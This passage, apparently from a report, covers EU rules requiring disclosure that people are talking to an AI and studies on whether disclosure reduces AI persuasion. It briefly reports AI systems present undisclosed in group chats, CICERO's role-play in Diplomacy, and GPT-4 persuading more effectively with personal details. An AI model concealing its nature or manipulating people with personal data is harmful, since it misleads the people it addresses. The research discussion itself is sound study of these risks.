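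Companies must tell people by the first interaction that they are talking to an AI, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form (Faegre Drinker, 2026), but the extra time does not apply to telling people that they are talking to an AI.

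The European Commission published guidance on these duties on 20 July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* points out that the guidance limits the scope of the exception for obvious cases, so companies can't rely heavily on it. The Commission said in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that the guidance would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The legal duties do not depend on that step.

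Disclosure is most useful where people would otherwise not notice the AI. In the undisclosed group chats, a notice would have told people that an AI was present, which they could hardly have worked out for themselves. Disclosure may also make people more wary, as Diplomacy players were of CICERO.

But people who know they are talking to an AI may still find it persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought it was human. This may be because good arguments made them suspect an AI, or because they found it easier to concede to a machine. When the researchers adjusted for this belief, GPT-4 with personal details kept most of its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

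A disclosure rule also works only if the people who run the AI obey it. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot has good reason to comply, but a fraudster who is already breaking the law has little to lose by leaving out the notice. If honest chatbots routinely identify themselves, people may assume that anyone who doesn't must be human, which would make the fraudster's job easier.

Finally, just as knowing that a player is an AI doesn't reveal its role, knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't tell a customer whether it is there to help them or to sell them something. Customers would learn more from a notice that also said who runs the AI and what it is meant to achieve, but none of the experiments described here tested one.
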